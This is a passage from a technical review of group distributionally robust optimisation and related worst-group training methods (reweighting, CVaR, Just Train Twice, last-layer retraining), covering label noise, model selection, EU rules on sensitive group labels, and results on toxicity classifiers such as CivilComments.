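Even with a strong penalty, small groups suffer more from memorisation than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new photographs than on the training set, while in the largest group the drop was 1.0 point. The training loss therefore understates how badly the model will do on a small group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that depends on the number of training examples in the group, $n_g$:

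$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The developer chooses the constant $C$. Setting $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, adds 0.27 to the training loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group therefore counts as the worse of the two unless its training loss before this addition is at least 0.23 lower.

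The added term is a constant for each group, so it changes only the weights on the groups and not the gradient of any group's loss. It would therefore have no effect in average training, and it can't help a network whose gradients have already vanished. Sagawa and colleagues tested it together with the strong penalty. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. If $C$ is too large, the small groups improve at the expense of the large ones.

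All these settings need tuning, and Sagawa and colleagues chose the ones with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. For Waterbirds, they made the validation set much more balanced than the training data, and they warn that tuning would be noisier without that balance. If a developer has only 20 validation examples in a rare language, each additional error lowers that group's accuracy by 5 percentage points, so the developer could easily pick the wrong settings by chance.

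Group DRO still helped when the group labels were imperfect. In a supplementary test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for lipstick and added four attributes of little relevance, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% when it minimised average loss.

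### Why fixed weights are not equivalent

Reweighting is simpler than group DRO because the developer sets the weights once, usually in inverse proportion to group size. Whether fixed weights could do the same job depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that there is always a fixed mixture of the groups on which the group DRO model also has the lowest average loss. Finding that mixture would require solving the group DRO problem, so this doesn't save any work.

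Neural networks have non-convex losses, so there may be no fixed weights for which minimising the weighted loss gives the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points and a single parameter between 0 and 1. One parameter value gives a low loss on the first point and a loss of 1.0 on the second, and another does the reverse. The group DRO solution lies between them and has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Suppose the low loss is 0 and the group DRO solution has a loss of 0.6 on both points. Its weighted loss is then 0.6 whatever the weights. But one of the points must have a weight of at least 0.5, and the parameter value that gives zero loss on that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. So one of the two extreme values always has a lower weighted loss than the group DRO solution, even though its worst-case loss is 1.0.

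A developer doing refusal training could face a similar choice if the only options were a model that refuses everything, one that answers everything, and one that makes a moderate number of both kinds of error. If the third model is bad enough, every fixed weighting of harmful and harmless requests will favour one of the first two. Group DRO would still choose the third, because its worst group has a lower error rate than theirs. Developers have many more options in practice, so the example shows only what can go wrong.

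Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods experimentally, tuning each one separately. For reweighting they sampled every group equally often. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Worst group: average training | Worst group: reweighting | Worst group: group DRO | Average: average training | Average: reweighting | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
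| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

On the image datasets, reweighting achieved most of the improvement. Group DRO gained a further 5.6 points on CelebA, but chance could explain this because the standard errors of the two figures are 2.3 and 2.8 points. The main evidence for group DRO over reweighting comes from MultiNLI, where reweighting did slightly worse than average training and group DRO did 11 points better. Equal sampling gives each example in MultiNLI's smallest group about 23 times its usual influence, whether or not the model's loss on that group is high. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised the rare group and made the model worse on the others. Group DRO can reduce a small group's weight once its loss is low.

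### What the convergence proof covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges, under certain conditions. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the difference, after $T$ steps, between the model's worst-group loss and the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed parameters could achieve. The expected value of this gap is at most proportional to

$$m\sqrt{\frac{a + b\log m}{T}}$$

where $a$ depends on how large the parameters and the gradient can get, and $b$ on how large the loss can get. Four times as many steps halve the bound, and twice as many groups slightly more than double it.

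The proof requires a convex loss, so it can apply to training a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, but not to training the language model itself. For neural networks, Sagawa and colleagues offer only experimental evidence that the algorithm behaves well. The bound also applies to a model whose parameters are averaged over all training steps, whereas developers normally use the parameters from a single step.

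The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the algorithm draws its examples. When these come from a fixed training set, a small $\varepsilon_T$ guarantees that the worst-group loss is close to the lowest achievable on that set, but not on new data. The CelebA networks, for example, had perfect training accuracy but only 41.1% worst-group accuracy on new photographs. Even the lowest achievable worst-group loss may be high if the model cannot do better on some group.

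Proofs for non-convex losses are still far from covering a language model. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves convergence for a single artificial neuron with squared loss. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) covers a broad class of non-convex problems and uses group DRO as an example, but assumes the objective's shape has an additional property.

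Work on convex losses has mostly improved speed. Sagawa and colleagues' bound requires on the order of $m^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ examples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-group loss, where $m$ is the number of groups. In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) reduced this by a factor of about $m$, or about 100 times fewer examples for 100 groups. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

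Soma and colleagues improve on the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues by changing how it picks groups. Sagawa and colleagues draw every group equally often and then scale the model's update by the group's weight. If there are 100 groups and one has nearly all the weight, about 99% of the draws hardly change the model. Soma and colleagues instead draw each group with a probability equal to its current weight, so most draws come from the groups that matter at that point. When they update the weights, they divide the loss by this probability to compensate for how rarely the other groups come up.

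Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, found that that analysis did not properly account for how the observed losses depend on the algorithm's earlier choices of group. They reached the same reduction with a corrected method. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) addresses the dependence on $1/\varepsilon^2$, which means that halving the error takes four times as many examples. For fixed training sets, it builds on a method whose computation grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ instead.

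Soma and colleagues tested their algorithms on linear models. One task was predicting income from US census data, with six groups defined by race and gender. Others used up to 100 artificial groups. Their algorithms converged faster than the original algorithm, and the advantage grew with the number of groups. In safety training, however, speed is rarely the main obstacle. The convergence bounds assume that the algorithm can always draw a fresh example from any group, but a developer with only 56 examples in a rare language will soon have to repeat them.

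Zhang and colleagues also studied this situation, using a version of group DRO for groups of unequal size that draws more examples from the larger groups at each step. If the smallest group has 100 examples, the method learns groups of up to 10,000 examples at nearly the best possible rate for their size. The shortage of examples in the smallest group then does not slow learning in those larger groups, but it still limits what the model can learn about the smallest group.

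### Groups that dominate the maximum

Zhang and colleagues propose minimising the average of the $k$ highest group losses instead of the maximum, to stop one inherently difficult or badly labelled group from determining the outcome. In the example with three groups and $k = 2$, the objective would be $(1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$, and no group, including the rare language, could have a weight above 0.5, however long its loss stayed high. However, this gives weaker protection to a group that is doing badly for reasons that training could fix.

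Another option is to subtract from each group's loss an estimate of the lowest loss achievable on it, as Oren and colleagues did for topics. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) generalises this with a calibration term for each group that keeps any one group from dominating. If the lowest achievable loss were 0.9 for the rare language and 0.2 for the harmless requests that sound harmful, their excess losses would be 0.1 and 0.4. Training would then shift towards the harmless requests, where the loss could fall further. But an estimate of 0.9 may itself reflect poor training data in the rare language, in which case the correction would subtract loss that a better dataset could have removed.

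### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO prepares a model for changes in the mixture of groups but assumes that each group stays the same. That assumption is doubtful for safety data because, for example, people may phrase harmful requests in Hausa differently next year. It is weakest for small groups, where a few dozen examples may not be typical of the group in the first place.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) extends group DRO to cover both kinds of change. The method lets each group's distribution move by a distance of up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so a small group can move further than a large one. On Waterbirds, the smallest group can move about eight times as far as the largest.

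During training, their method shifts the network's internal representation of an example, just before the final layer, a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step exceeds the permitted distance, the method shortens it. It then uses the loss at the shifted point, instead of the ordinary loss, to update both the group weights and the model. Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment also depends on $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, but it changes only how much a group counts, whereas shifting the examples also changes what the model learns from them.

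To test this, Jo and colleagues made the smallest group differ between training and testing. In their version of CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training photographs and all wore glasses in the test photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 59.8% with group DRO and 72.1% with the new method, while average accuracy was 92.4% with group DRO and 91.3% with the new method. In their version of Waterbirds, the smallest group contained waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing, and the gain in worst-group accuracy was smaller, from 91.7% to 93.7%. On the original datasets, which lack these shifts, the new method improved on group DRO by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. The new method therefore helps mostly when a group changes between training and testing.

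Earlier researchers had found that three species of landbird in the Waterbirds dataset are mislabelled as waterbirds. After correcting these labels, Jo and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% for ordinary group DRO, up from 90.6%, so the labelling errors explained some of the method's apparent weakness.

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar method in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*. Their method shifts the input instead of the internal representation, and penalises the size of the shift instead of capping it. They tested it on financial data with a small network.

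Jo and colleagues prove convergence with the same bound as Sagawa and colleagues, but only for a network whose internal representation stays fixed during training. They test only on images and leave text to future work. Their assumption that a shifted example keeps its label holds for a slightly altered picture of a waterbird, but it is harder to justify for safety data, where a small change in wording can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

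## Group labels: who needs them, and what can replace them

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but most safety data don't have group labels. Several methods find the neglected examples without them. Developers still need some group labels to choose between trained models and to test the one they choose.

Developers need group labels on the validation set to calculate worst-group accuracy when they compare versions of a model trained with different settings. They also need labels on the final test set, whatever training method they used. Without knowing which test prompts are in Hausa, for example, a developer can't measure how often the model wrongly refuses them.

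### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to get group labels is to pay crowdworkers. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the toxicity task based on CivilComments as an example of how expensive this can be, because annotators have to check each comment for every identity it might mention. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the dataset with 148,304 training comments. Checking each of them for eight identities would take nearly 1.2 million judgements, even with one annotator per comment. Labelling only the validation set, which has 24,278 comments, would take about a sixth as many.

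Keyword lists can supply group labels with almost no effort. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word, which a short script can check. Identity words are harder to match, because a list that includes "black" will pick up comments about black coffee and miss comments that refer to Black people in slang. Software can also detect a text's language, though it makes errors on short messages and those that mix languages, and it can estimate a writer's dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues worked with tweets from "African American" and "White American" groups that earlier researchers had estimated this way.

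Developers who write or generate prompts to fill the categories of a harm taxonomy already have the group labels. Each AfriGuard prompt, for example, was produced for a particular country and language, so those labels were known from the start. Real requests arrive without a category, so someone has to assign one. A language model can do this for millions of requests, but it is likely to make the most mistakes on the kinds of text it understands least, which may come from the groups the developer wants to help. The models tested on AfriGuard were poor at sorting prompts into harm categories, as described earlier.

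Even an accurate annotator becomes unreliable when a group is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests belong to a rare group, and that an annotator recognises 95% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag 95 requests correctly and 495 wrongly, so only 16% of the requests it flags will belong to the group.

### From 16 groups to 160

The usual test on CivilComments uses eight identities (male, female, White, Black, LGBTQ, Muslim, Christian and other religions) and two labels, toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups. Extending the test to ten languages would make 160. The smallest group in Yang and colleagues' version has 1,003 training comments. If a language supplied 1% of the comments, that group would have about ten comments in that language.

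The 16 groups also overlap, because one comment can mention both women and Muslims. Group DRO isn't designed for overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues ran it on four, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. This puts Muslims and Christians in the same group, so a low error rate for one can mask a high error rate for the other. Giving every combination of identities its own group would solve both problems, but eight yes-or-no identities have 256 combinations, which would make 5,120 groups with two labels and ten languages.

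Some of those groups would be empty. NICO++, an image dataset that Yang and colleagues used, has 6 attributes and 60 classes, which makes 360 groups for 62,657 training images. The largest group has 811 images and the smallest has none. An empty group has no training loss for group DRO to reduce. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of rebalancing the data, and on datasets where some attributes were missing from training, none did better on average than ordinary training.

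Small groups also distort test results. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of 160 groups, and the test set has 20 examples from each. There is then an 84% chance that at least one group will score 70% or lower by luck. A developer who retrained the model to help that group would be responding to noise. Merging similar groups would reduce this risk but could hide real differences, so it is better to collect more test examples where possible.

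### Training on the highest losses

Hashimoto and colleagues designed their method for online services that don't know their users' demographics. Instead of asking which group is worst off, it considers every way of reweighting the training data that stays within a certain distance of the original distribution $P$, and minimises the loss under the worst of them. They measure the distance to a reweighted distribution $Q$ by the chi-square divergence:

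$$D_{\chi^2}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Here $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ changes the weight of an example. The distributions within a distance $r$ of $P$ form a "ball" around it. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a ball with $r = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$ contains the distribution of every group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. The worst loss within the ball is therefore at least as high as the loss on any such group, so lowering it lowers the upper bound on each group's loss. For groups as small as 10% of the data, $r$ is 81.

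The same objective has a form that is easier to train with:

$$\min_{\eta} \left\{ C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\left[(\ell - \eta)_+^2\right]} + \eta \right\}$$

The constant $C$ depends on $\alpha$, and $(\ell - \eta)_+$ is the amount by which an example's loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. Examples below the threshold have no effect on training, and the gradients of those above it are weighted in proportion to the excess. If $\eta$ is 0.5, an example with a loss of 1.0 gets five times the weight of one with a loss of 0.6, because it exceeds the threshold by 0.5 rather than 0.1. In practice, developers can treat $\eta$ as a setting to tune.

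This method kept accuracy at about 80% in the two-group simulation from the first section, where average training drove away almost all of one group's users. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested it on an autocomplete system for tweets. They asked people recruited online to type out tweets with the system's help and rate it, then used the answers to simulate users joining and leaving. Among those typing tweets in African American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Results for tweets in standard American English fell slightly.

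The method assumes that a neglected group stands out by its high losses. It works best when everyone in a group has about the same loss, because the threshold then separates the groups cleanly. Training may concentrate on the wrong examples if a well-served group contains a set of unusually hard ones as large as the neglected group. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that outliers planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority, and they advise against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans or criminal justice.

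Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a simpler version of the same idea. It is the average loss on the worst-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

The cap on each weight $q_i$ prevents the maximisation from putting all the weight on a single example. The highest-loss examples all receive the maximum weight, and the rest receive none. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, CVaR is at least as high as the loss on any group.

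Mislabelled examples are a serious problem for both methods, because a wrong label produces a high loss when the model is right. A model that gives 95% probability to the correct answer has a loss of about 3.0 if the annotator recorded the opposite. Suppose that in a dataset of 10,000 comments, 500 from a neglected group have a loss of 1.0 each, 500 mislabelled comments have a loss of 3.0 each, and the rest have a loss of 0.1 each. With $\alpha$ at 5%, CVaR would train only on the mislabelled comments. With $\alpha$ at 10%, it would also train on the neglected group, but half of the comments it used would still be mislabelled.

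Liu and colleagues found that CVaR was also erratic on standard benchmarks, because the set of highest-loss examples keeps changing during training. The worst group on Waterbirds is about 1% of the training data and made up between 1% and 10% of the examples CVaR selected. At some points CVaR gave extra weight to only 20% of that group's pictures.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, selects its examples once and keeps them. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, which form the error set $E$. It then trains a second model from the start, with extra weight on the error set:

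$$\min_{\theta} \left\{ \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \right\}$$

The first model has to stop training early, because if it fitted all the data, as the large networks in the previous section did, the error set would be empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, and stopping much earlier or later lowered worst-group accuracy.

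Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the same benchmarks, treating group DRO as an upper limit on what to expect from a method without group labels in training. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Group labels on training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 |
| CVaR | No | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
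| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Across these three datasets and CivilComments, JTT closed on average 75% of the gap between average training and group DRO. JTT uses no group labels in training, but the final settings for all four methods in the table were chosen using them.

JTT seems to work by giving the groups better weights, and it matters little which pictures from each group are in the error set. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' figures imply an error set of roughly 260 pictures, which included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. More than half of the set consisted of waterbirds on water, a group on which average training already reached 96.3% accuracy. These pictures were useful too, because waterbirds are less common than landbirds in the data. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced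 every picture in the full set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy barely changed, at 86.0%.

Worst-group accuracy depended on keeping the error set fixed, or nearly so. It fell to 77.1% and 72.1% when Liu and colleagues rebuilt the set from the second model's mistakes every 10 or 20 passes, but rebuilding it every 50 passes did no harm. This supports their explanation of why CVaR, which reselects its examples at every step, performed worse.

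JTT assumes that the first model's mistakes come mainly from neglected groups. Random labelling errors break this assumption. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments belong to a neglected group and another 300 have wrong labels. If the first model misclassifies 90% of each, the error set will contain 90 useful comments and 270 with wrong labels, and JTT will give all of them extra weight when training the second model. A developer with correct validation labels can limit the damage by reducing $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, JTT is the same as average training.

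When annotators are biased, the outcome depends on how common the bias is. If they marked most harmless comments in African American English as toxic, the first model will probably learn to do the same. It will then disagree with the labels on the few comments that annotators correctly marked as harmless, and giving those extra weight would help speakers of the dialect. But if annotators labelled most of the comments correctly, the first model will probably disagree with the few wrong labels. Those comments will then enter the error set, and the second model will learn the bias more strongly.

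### Inferring the groups

A developer who has group labels for only a few hundred examples can also train a classifier to predict the attribute for the rest, then run group DRO as usual. This assumes that the labelled examples are typical of the rest and that the attribute is recognisable from the text. Since the classifier predicts only the attribute, a comment with the wrong toxicity label won't get extra weight just because its loss is high. But a harmless comment about Muslims that an annotator has marked as toxic will still be in the group of toxic comments about Muslims, and group DRO will train on it there.

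Clustering requires no group labels for training. Liu and colleagues credit Nimit Sohoni and colleagues with proposing it in 2020. The developer trains an ordinary model, clusters the examples within each correct label by their internal representations, and treats each cluster as a group. This assumes that the model represents the neglected examples similarly to one another and differently from the rest. The clusters may instead divide comments by length or topic. Mislabelled examples can also form a cluster. Threats that annotators have marked as harmless resemble other threats more than they resemble harmless comments, so they may form a high-loss cluster within the harmless label. Group DRO would then put the most weight on teaching the model that these threats are harmless.

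Other methods infer groups from a model's errors or, in some work on refusals, from what the model forgets as it trains. These methods can only find groups that differ in the signal they use. If a model is equally unsure about harmless medical questions and harmless chemistry questions, its losses won't distinguish them, although a developer may have good reasons to measure them separately.

### Retraining only the last layer

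A neural network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers extract from a text or picture. Last-layer retraining leaves the earlier layers unchanged and fits a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known version called deep feature reweighting. This method cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, then retrains the last layer with a penalty that encourages the model to use few features. For 160 groups with 20 examples each, a developer would need only 3,200 labelled examples.

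This method doesn't pick examples by their loss, so it isn't especially likely to pick mislabelled ones. But in a group of only 20 examples, a single wrong label affects 5% of the group's data.

The method assumes that the earlier layers already extract the features the task requires. Yang and colleagues tested this by rebalancing the data for the last layer and for the earlier layers separately. Rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations, and by 11.9 points where one class was much rarer than another. Where an attribute was rare in the training data, rebalancing the last layer made no difference, and rebalancing the earlier layers added only 1.1 points. Where attributes were missing altogether, rebalancing the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

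These results suggest that last-layer retraining could help a toxicity classifier that relies too heavily on identity words, because the classifier may also have learned features that distinguish an insult from a neutral mention. Retraining is unlikely to help a model that processes Twi very poorly, because its earlier layers have few useful features for a new last layer to combine.

### Wrong group labels

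Stromberg and colleagues studied what happens when the correct answers are right but some attribute labels are wrong. Their mathematical model has four groups, formed by two classes and two attributes. Each of the two minority groups makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and each attribute label is wrong with probability $p$. The share of the data that appears to belong to each minority group is then

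$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right)$$

The second term is the number of majority examples mislabelled as minority. When the majority is large, even a low error rate produces many such errors. If $\pi_0$ is 2% and $p$ is 5%, each minority group appears to make up 4.3% of the data, and only 44% of the examples in it belong there.

A developer who balances the data using these labels wants each of the four groups to make up 25% of the result. Stromberg and colleagues derive a formula for the true share of each minority group after this balancing. For $\pi_0 = 2\%$, it gives the following:

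| Wrong attribute labels | True share of each minority group after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 2% |

When 5% of the labels are wrong, more than half of the intended share is lost. At 50%, the labels are random and balancing does nothing. Stromberg and colleagues proved that in this model, worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as the error rate rises, until it matches that of average training. The result is the same whether the developer removes majority examples or gives minority examples more weight. Average training isn't affected because it ignores group labels.

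The proof covers a linear classifier with unlimited data, groups whose examples are spread in the same symmetrical way around different centres, and labelling errors that are equally likely in every group, which real errors rarely are. It covers fixed weights but not group DRO, whose weights depend on the measured losses. Wrong group labels would distort those losses. If the true loss is 1.0 on the minority and 0.2 on the majority, a group labelled as the minority but containing only 44% minority examples will have a measured loss of about 0.55, so group DRO would underestimate the minority's loss. Sagawa and colleagues' test with lipstick in place of gender, described in the previous section, shows that group DRO can still keep much of its benefit when the labels are imperfect.

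Stromberg and colleagues' own method ignores the group labels and trains a linear model with such a strong penalty that it can use only a few features, which they expect to be the spurious ones. It then treats the examples this model gets wrong as the minority and gives them more weight when retraining the last layer. They report that on several public datasets, this beats the leading methods that rely on group labels once 5% of the training data is noisy. Like JTT, the method depends on the first model's mistakes, so wrong class labels would lead it to give more weight to the wrong examples, and their analysis leaves out such errors. They also keep a small, correctly labelled set for choosing the settings.

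### Choosing a model without group labels

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the choice of final model mattered as much as the training method. JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA when they chose its settings by worst-group validation accuracy, but only 62.5% and 40.6% when they chose by average accuracy. Average training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy beat those lower figures, reaching 72.6% and 47.2%. Switching from worst-group to average accuracy for selection also lowered CVaR's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, from 64.4% to 36.1%.

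The labelled validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was still 86.9% with a tenth of the usual validation set (119 pictures), but it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it was 82.2% with a twentieth of the usual set (993 pictures), slightly higher than with the full set. Both datasets have only four groups, so a safety developer with 160 groups would need a much larger set.

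Yang and colleagues examined the problem on a larger scale, training over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They considered developers who have group labels for both training and validation data, for validation data only, or for neither. Group labels on the training data greatly improved the methods designed to use them, such as group DRO. When the training data had no group labels, losing the validation labels too lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2% on average, as long as the developer chose models by worst-class accuracy.

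Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any class, so for a safety classifier it is the lower of its accuracies on harmful and harmless texts. It requires only the correct answers, which developers have anyway. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared it with other ways of deciding when to stop training, and measured how far each fell short of the best possible choice:

| Criterion for choosing the model | Average loss in worst-group accuracy, in points |
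|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 |

The loss varied between datasets. On a set of chest X-rays, choosing by overall accuracy lost 30.9 points, while choosing by worst-class accuracy lost only 0.4. Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 5.0 points on CelebA and 3.2 on CivilComments, the only one of the six datasets related to safety.

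A developer of a guard model or a refusal-trained model should therefore at least choose between models by worst-class accuracy, which rules out a model that refuses everything. But this criterion can miss a small group inside a large class. Suppose model A is right on 92% of harmful requests and 94% of harmless ones, but on only 50% of harmless requests in Hausa. For model B, the figures are 91%, 94% and 80%. The developer would choose model A, because its worst-class accuracy is one point higher. If Hausa makes up 1% of harmless requests, the 30-point difference in that language changes accuracy on the whole class by only 0.3 points.

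### When the label is sensitive data

Group labels that describe users can also create a legal problem. With ten exceptions, Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing personal data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, as well as data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. A developer who runs a classifier over chat logs to guess which users are gay or Muslim may be creating sensitive data that didn't exist before, and even a wrong guess could harm the user if it leaked. The prohibition covers data that "reveal" a trait, so the developer can't safely assume that a guess is exempt.

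Labels for other groups are less risky. Recording that a comment mentions Muslims does not usually reveal the writer's religion, although it may if the writer mentions being Muslim. Templates such as those of Khorramrouz and Levy describe nobody in particular. Harm categories are usually unproblematic, but a question about self-harm can reveal something about the user's health. A dialect label is close to a guess about the writer's ethnicity.

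One exception in Article 9 is explicit consent. A developer could ask volunteers to state their identity and test the model on their prompts, though volunteers may not be typical of their group. Another exception is substantial public interest, but it requires a basis in a law with suitable safeguards. The EU's AI Act provides that basis for detecting and correcting bias. The original provision, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, so the developer of a guard model outside that category could not rely on it.

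The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers companies that deploy high-risk systems, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These newly covered companies may process sensitive data in exceptional cases, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not require them to look for bias.

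Six conditions apply, and several of them would make worst-group training harder:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job.
- The developer must limit re-use of the data and protect them with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people may have access, and the developer must document it.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
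- The developer must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records must explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on access by others appears to make it hard to send users' messages to an outside language model or crowdworking company for labelling. The deletion rule is awkward for systems that developers retrain every few months, since each new version may need a new test. Because JTT and similar methods exist, a developer may find it harder to show that sensitive labels are strictly necessary for a whole training set than for a small validation or test set.

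In January 2026, while the amendment was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on it. They recommended that such processing continue to be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

The GDPR may also change. In October 2026, EU member states agreed their negotiating position on a separate reform that includes a new exception for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems. Their version adds safeguards to that exception, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The reform is not yet law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations with the European Parliament would begin only after the Parliament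 had agreed its own position.

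## Worst-group training of toxicity and other safety classifiers

Most evidence on worst-group training of safety classifiers comes from CivilComments, a dataset of comments on online articles. Its group labels record which identities a comment mentions, not who wrote it. On this dataset, group DRO performs much better on the worst group than training to minimise average loss, but balancing the data works about as well. One 2026 study found that group DRO can make a classifier's confidence scores, which moderators rely on, less reliable. There is very little evidence on worst-group training of the guard models that developers place around language models.

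### The 2021 starting point

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) contains the version of CivilComments that most later work uses, with about 450,000 comments. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and crowdworkers also recorded whether it mentioned any of eight identities. A majority vote settled each label.

The eight identities and two labels make 16 overlapping groups. The overlap does no harm in testing, where a comment can count in more than one group, but group DRO assumes that each training comment belongs to only one.

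Koh and colleagues tried three sets of groups that don't overlap. One had only two groups, toxic and harmless. Another split each of these by whether the comment mentions Black people, because harmless comments that did so had the lowest accuracy of any harmless group. The last had 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times with each method, and measured these accuracies in per cent:

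| Training method | Groups used in training | Average | Worst of 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | None | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Reweighting | Label | 89.8 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Label | 90.2 | 69.1 |
| Reweighting | Label and mention of Black people | 89.2 | 66.2 |
| Group DRO | Label and mention of Black people | 89.9 | 70.0 |

Only about 11% of the training comments are toxic, and giving them the same total weight as the harmless ones produced nearly all of the improvement. The best group DRO result was 0.8 points higher than class balancing, but its standard deviation across the five runs was 2.0 points. Group DRO with 512 groups performed similarly to the other versions. Singling out comments about Black people slightly improved accuracy on them but lowered it on some other groups, such as harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

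The table below shows the accuracies of the group DRO model trained on two groups, and the share of test comments about each identity that are toxic. The shares are calculated from the group sizes that Koh and colleagues report.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share (%) | Accuracy, harmless (%) | Accuracy, toxic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32 | 72.2 | 79.6 |
| White | 28 | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| LGBTQ | 27 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
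| Muslim | 23 | 80.7 | 72.1 |
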